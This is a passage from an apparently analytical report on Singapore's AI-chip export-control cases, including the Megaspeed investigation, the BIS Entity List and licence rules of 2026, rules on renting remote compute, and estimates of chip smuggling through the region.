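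In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, the police concluded that there was not enough evidence to show that she had committed any offence over the possible inaccurate declarations. They also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. She received a stern warning, which is an alternative to prosecution and not a conviction, and Singapore barred her from returning. She got her passport back on 26 February and left the same day.

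Koh reported that she was a director and managing director of Megaspeed only from March to November 2023, but both governments describe her as its chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed has said that she left in August 2025, when the police still had her passport. She could have cited the company register to argue that she had not been in charge, but the ministry did not say whether she did, or what the inaccurate information was.

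Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, defended the decision on 24 November. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) quotes him as saying that the authorities released her because there was "no basis for further prosecution". This is easier to accept for the declarations than for the statements to the police. Knowingly giving false information to the police can itself be an offence in Singapore, so the authorities apparently had a possible offence to consider. The ministry explained the decision by saying that Singapore had handled other such cases in a similar way.

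The decision also hindered the investigation. None of the six other people under investigation has been in Singapore since the inquiry began in February 2025, so when Alice Huang left, the police had no individual suspect in the country. The entry ban also makes it harder to question her again. Neither official account mentions a US request to keep her in Singapore, although the Justice Department was by then leading a criminal investigation of her former company.

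### The records that Singapore could not get

The Aperia prosecutors can argue that the buyers lied about the end user without showing where the servers ended up. The Megaspeed investigation looks harder, because the police are asking whether servers left Malaysia contrary to what companies had declared in Singapore. Suppose a company declared that 100 servers were going to a data centre in Malaysia. The paperwork in Singapore would look the same whether the machines stayed there or moved on a week later. To show that the declaration was false, the police would need something like this:

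- from the supplier, the serial numbers and what the buyer had said about the end user;
- from Malaysia, records of the servers' arrival and of any later export;
- from the final destination, evidence that the same machines turned up there.

Even then, prosecutors would have to show that whoever made the declaration knew at the time that it was false. The ministry said the police could not rely solely on the companies' declarations and had to verify them against records in the countries the servers came from and went to. It asked the US and the destination countries for help.

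The ministry's main complaint is that it has had only limited cooperation from Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), one of the suppliers that prosecutors treat as deceived in the fraud case. On 7 July 2025, two weeks after the check at Megaspeed, the police and the Attorney-General's Chambers met US authorities and asked for help in securing Supermicro's cooperation. From September, the police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. Sixteen months after the first meeting, Singapore said that it had still received only limited information or assistance.

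Supermicro disputed this. It also said that Megaspeed was "never" its customer, according to Gerut (2026), in *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend*. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle the matter. The ministry said only that information relating to the supplier was relevant to the police investigations, which cover several companies, and did not accuse Supermicro of selling to Megaspeed. If one of those companies bought Supermicro servers and passed them on, Megaspeed could have received them without appearing in Supermicro's customer records. The police would then need the records of sales to the intermediary.

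The US has not publicly answered the complaint. The joint statement, released five days after Singapore's, mentions neither Supermicro nor Singapore's requests. The lack of help may be because US prosecutors were building their own case and did not want to share evidence from it, but this is a guess. It is unclear whether Singapore made a formal request for legal assistance, which can lead a foreign court to order a company to hand over documents, or relied on meetings and letters. Supermicro could more easily decline an informal request.

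It is also uncertain whether the missing records would have changed the outcome for Alice Huang. Koh reported that the authorities cited the limited information from abroad to explain the lack of evidence against her. In its own text, the ministry described the unanswered requests and then the decision, but did not say that the lack of replies led to the decision.

The two governments have continued to discuss Megaspeed, including at a senior level in Washington when Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, visited on 12 and 13 November (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). Asked on 24 November whether the US had helped enough, Lawrence Wong said that Singapore had asked for some information and "not all of it was forthcoming". Singapore was still trying to establish with US officials who the end users of Megaspeed's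 chips were, and to verify the purchase documents.

### The Entity List rule

On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the rule, which gives these locations:

| Country | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Singapore | Megaspeed International, Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) |
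| Malaysia | MSFusion, Speedmatrix, PT Megaspeed International |
| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) |

Suppliers now need a US licence to send these companies any item subject to the EAR, a category much wider than AI chips. BIS will review applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it will refuse them unless the applicant can show good reason to approve them. The End-User Review Committee, which made the decision, has representatives from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. US law did not require it to seek public comment before acting.

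BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced computing hardware to unauthorised users or uses. It did not state in the rule that any of them had diverted a chip. AsiaOne, carrying a Reuters story, went further and described Megaspeed as a firm that US authorities allege has diverted chips to China. BIS does not have to prove diversion to list a company, so the listing is weaker evidence against Megaspeed than a criminal charge would be.

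The rule changes little for Nvidia's own sales, since the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. It matters more for server makers, resellers and parts suppliers, whom Nvidia's internal list did not bind. Senator Maria Cantwell had challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). The delay is hard to explain. Agencies sometimes hold back a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known of the US interest since agents visited it in June 2025.

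The listing does not currently extend automatically to sister companies that BIS has not named, which may be why it names seven companies and not just the parent. BIS wrote a rule in 2025 that would extend such restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, but has suspended it until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

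Apex is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba (Telecompaper, *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*), although the rule names no parent. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", denied that Apex had diverted any restricted chips and promised to "seek all legal avenues" (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). The denial does not fully answer the rule, because a company that has never diverted a chip could still pose a risk of doing so. But BIS has not published its evidence for that risk, which makes the listing difficult to rebut.

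Megaspeed did not immediately respond to Reuters about the listing. A week earlier it had said its business was lawful and complied with US export controls. It has also opened an internal investigation and said the reports about its business lack verifiable evidence.

Singapore enforces neither the Entity List nor the US chip limits. Lawrence Wong kept to this position the day after BIS filed the rule. He said Singapore did not want companies to use it to evade US controls, and that his government was working with Washington on a mechanism for sharing information "where America can do its own enforcement". He gave no details of how the mechanism would work, and called the task complex because Singapore does not have full information on where the chips end up.

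## US licence rules for Singapore and judgements of its enforcement

The US wrote a country-wide licence requirement for Singapore in January 2025, dropped it before most of it took effect, and imposed a different one in November 2026. Such a requirement covers even buyers under no suspicion, unlike the Entity List, which restricts named companies.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The exemptions and the chance of approval depended on the country. The top tier consisted of 18 US allies, and the bottom tier of China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Singapore was in Tier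 Two, with around 150 other countries.

Each Tier Two country had a cap on computing power. BIS would presume approval until a country had used up its allocation, and presume denial after that, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. The allocation was 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For Nvidia's H100:

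- 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second × 8 = about 15,800 TPP per chip;
- 790 million ÷ 15,800 = about 50,000 chips over three years.

Unlike the threshold in Singapore's own list, TPP counts calculations on the low-precision numbers that AI models use. At a rough price of US$30,000 per H100, Singapore's whole allocation would have cost about US$1.5 billion. Megaspeed reportedly bought more than three times that amount, although its data centres are in several countries.

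Companies could also apply for a trusted status that gave them access to chips outside the country's cap. Singapore's response focused on this route. In a reply published by the Ministry of Trade and Industry, Tan See Leng told parliament in the February 2025 debate that the government would ensure US cloud companies could keep operating in Singapore under the "universal" version of the status, and would support local companies that applied for the "national" one. Jamus Lim had asked whether Singapore was seeking promotion to Tier One and what the US wanted in return. Tan answered that Washington had not communicated any prerequisites. He expected little harm to Singapore's own chip industry, which makes older types of chip for cars, appliances and industrial equipment.

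### What still applied after May 2025

Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Instead, BIS issued guidance in which it warned exporters about signs of diversion and the risk of breaking US law by using Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS also told them that they might need a licence if they knew that chips would train AI models for Chinese military-intelligence or weapons of mass destruction purposes. The guidance did not require a licence for ordinary sales to Singapore.

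From November 2023, exporters needed a US licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the company was located. The rule therefore covered a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba but not a cloud company owned by Singaporeans.

For about a year, it was unclear whether even this requirement was still in force. The Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations, as Holland & Knight (2026) explain, so exporters asked whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had stopped enforcing it along with the rest of the rule. On 31 May 2026, BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that a licence was still required. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* names Singapore as one of the places where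 exporters could not rely on the buyer's address alone.

In January 2026, BIS published a rule in the Federal Register that allowed case-by-case review of exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, if the applicant met certain conditions. It kept the presumption of denial for exports to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. On paper, exporters then had a better chance of getting a licence to send H200s to a Chinese company in China than to its subsidiary in Singapore.

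### The licence rule of November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect when it was published three days later. The rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS described the five countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others to the list.

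The US rules mainly cover advanced chips (classification 3A090), computers and assemblies that contain them (4A090), and products listed elsewhere that reach the same performance. Unlike Singapore's list, they cover an H100 whether it is loose or in a server. They also apply to Nvidia's chips made in Taiwan, because those chips are made with US technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the provision covering such foreign-made chips when it removed most of the Diffusion Rule.

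Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, as long as the exporter reports the sales. For buyers in Singapore that are not on the Entity List, the position has changed as follows:

| Rule | US-headquartered buyer | Singapore-headquartered buyer | Chinese-headquartered buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force from November 2023 to November 2026 | No licence | No licence | Licence |
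| AI Diffusion Rule as written, never enforced | Licence or trusted status | Licence under the country's cap, or trusted status | Licence |
| In force since 19 November 2026 | No licence if the exporter reports | Licence | Licence |

The requirement also applies to transfers within a country. If the rule had been in force earlier, Aperia International's alleged resale of 917 servers would have needed a US licence even if the servers had never left Singapore, provided they contained covered chips and the buyers had no US parent. US prosecutors could then have brought a case without showing that anything reached China. The licence requirement would also let BIS check the buyer before the sale, which was previously the supplier's job, though a buyer willing to lie to Dell about the end user could also lie to BIS.

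It is unclear how much the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted the rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. (A presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) Stan (2026), in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*, cites a Semafor report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put off adding Singapore several times, until his department was criticised.

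### Chinese companies that rent chips

The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies rent over the internet. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that renting out computing capacity remotely was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Data centres could therefore generally rent computing power to customers who could not have bought the chips.

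The new rule requires a licence from anyone who supplies advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. This requirement applies worldwide, and the exemption for US-headquartered buyers in the five countries does not cover it. BIS will review these applications case by case.

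"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 with the same TPP. Renting that cluster would mean using 2.7 times the limit.

The limit applies to a single data centre, or to several networked to work as one. A customer might therefore try to rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. Splitting the chips this way would make it harder to train one large model, which needs fast links between its chips, but would be much less of a problem for running finished models. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advise companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity, so these details may change.

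If a data centre starts providing significant computing power to Chinese companies after it has bought its chips, its owner or operator must also get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reports that the whole rule takes effect after 90 days, but BIS applied that period only to data centres already providing such services.

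Garekar also reports that online retailers and social media companies, such as Sea and TikTok's local operations, get an exemption. BIS's narrower wording exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that selects which products or videos to show a user. The exemption would let TikTok's Chinese parent use rented chips for these systems, but would not cover training a general-purpose language model.

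What the law was before the rule is also disputed. Garekar writes that renting computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent was not illegal until BIS acted. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements in the rule about whether earlier arrangements were legal "contestable". This could matter for Megaspeed, whose business is renting out computing power. It may have broken no US rule by serving Chinese customers if they only rented chips that stayed in Malaysia, but shipping the same chips to China without a licence would have been an offence.

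### Singapore's reply

Singapore's digital and trade ministries issued a joint statement within hours. They said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and exploring with the US how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies", according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). In the statement, they also restated Singapore's usual position on companies that evade other countries' controls, but did not dispute the US description of Singapore as a diversion risk.

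Josephine Teo, the digital minister, was in San Francisco that day and made "trusted access" her main request. She has not said publicly what this would involve. It would probably benefit local and other non-US data centre operators, because the exemption already covers Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Garekar describes the result as a two-tier market, in which a Singaporean cloud company needs a licence to buy chips that a neighbouring American competitor can buy without one. The ministers had tried to avoid a similar problem under the Diffusion Rule by helping local companies apply for trusted status. The new rule has no country cap, but it singles out Singapore and four other countries, whereas the Diffusion Rule had placed Singapore in Tier Two with most of the world.

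Teo played down any wider rift with the US, saying it was useful to look at the whole relationship and not at "one part of it, at one point in time" (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). She declined to discuss her government's complaint that the US had given little help with the Megaspeed investigation.

Lawrence Wong went further on 17 November, saying that the government could facilitate American checks if the US had concerns about how companies in Singapore used advanced chips (Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). He thought that Singapore could manage the effect on transshipment volumes, and was more concerned about the supply of chips for companies and data centres in Singapore.

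The offer fits Singapore's position that it will not enforce US controls itself but will let the US do so. BIS had already made such a check at Megaspeed in June 2025. US inspectors in Singapore can count only the chips that are there, and in the server fraud case and the Megaspeed investigation, the servers had already gone to Malaysia.

Tham supports the prime minister's point about transshipment with Nvidia's billing figures from late 2024, which say little about chip flows two years later.

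### How much smuggling runs through Singapore

Singapore is a transshipment hub for goods in general. Whether it is a hub for smuggling AI chips depends on how many chips reach China illegally and what share of them passes through Singapore. There are rough estimates of the number of chips, but no good public estimate of Singapore's share.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers cannot observe the trade directly. They have to extrapolate from known deals and from chips on sale in China, then guess how much they have missed. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least US$1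 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US tightened its controls that spring. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals.

If each of the 917 servers in the charges against Shi Bingzhe held eight chips, they held about 7,300 chips in total, or 5% of the median estimate for 2024. That share is probably too high, because the reported value of "more than US$100 million" works out at a little over US$100,000 per server, well below the usual price of an eight-chip H100 machine. Some of the purchases were also made in early 2025, and nobody has shown publicly that any of the servers reached China. However, the 917 servers are only part of what Aperia allegedly bought.

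At US$30,000 per chip, Megaspeed's US$4.8 billion in purchases would amount to about 160,000 chips, more than the median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. Nobody has established how many of them, if any, left the data centres they were bought for, so it would be wrong to add them to an estimate of smuggling. But even a small share, if diverted, would be thousands of chips.

The evidence on routes points to Malaysia at least as much as to Singapore. In both of Singapore's own investigations, the servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, and the public record does not show where they went next. In August 2025, US prosecutors in California charged two Chinese nationals whose company had allegedly shipped Nvidia chips to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. In November 2025, US prosecutors in Florida charged four people over chips allegedly sent to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

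These cases are too few, and depend too much on where investigators looked, to show that most smuggled chips pass through Singapore. They do support the narrower claim that some buyers used Singapore companies to order servers and send them on, probably because suppliers trusted a Singapore buyer.

### Judgements of Singapore's enforcement

In January 2025, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the US House committee on competition with China, wrote to the national security adviser about DeepSeek. They argued that countries like Singapore should face strict licensing unless they were willing to crack down on transshipment to China. In Singapore's parliament, Jamus Lim asked how the government would repair any damage to the country's credibility after US agencies had flagged it as a hub for illicit chips.

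Singapore can reply that it did crack down, charging three men within a month of the letter and later freezing a S$55 million house. BIS still added Singapore to its licence list, citing a risk of diversion, which can be high even where the police are diligent. In the same rule, BIS separately threatened "countries that tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and a downgrade in the US export control system, but it did not accuse Singapore of being one. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its choice. Without that evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether Singapore is on the list because of Megaspeed, intelligence about other companies, or the amount of hardware it handles.

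The day after BIS announced the rule, Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce who heads the agency, met Teo. Singapore's digital ministry said that both had acknowledged a "strong track record of cooperation" between their agencies. Such praise is routine after diplomatic meetings, but it seems inconsistent with the home affairs ministry's complaint about US help over Supermicro five days earlier.

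It is fair to criticise the cases as slow, though the criticism applies to both countries. Twenty-one months after the first charges, no reported trial had begun in Singapore. The US investigation of Megaspeed, which began in 2024, had led to no announced charges by late November 2026. Singapore's explanation is that the evidence is abroad. This is more convincing for Megaspeed than for the Aperia case, which does not depend on where the servers went.

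There is also little public evidence of inspections. Tham's report cites only one US on-site check as a precedent for Wong's offer, the June 2025 visit to Megaspeed. There may have been others, since neither government routinely publishes them. Wong offered to facilitate checks if the US raised concerns, whereas regular visits could also catch companies that nobody had reported.

The limits of Singapore's law are partly its own choice. Singapore has no duty to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but it could write its own, as Malaysia did for AI chips in 2025. A similar permit requirement would give Singapore Customs a record of every loose H100 leaving the country and an offence to charge when a trader ships one without a permit. Singapore would also be adopting a control aimed mainly at China, after Balakrishnan told parliament that Singapore should say the same thing to Beijing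 and Washington. Malaysia is on the same US licence list as Singapore despite its permit requirement.
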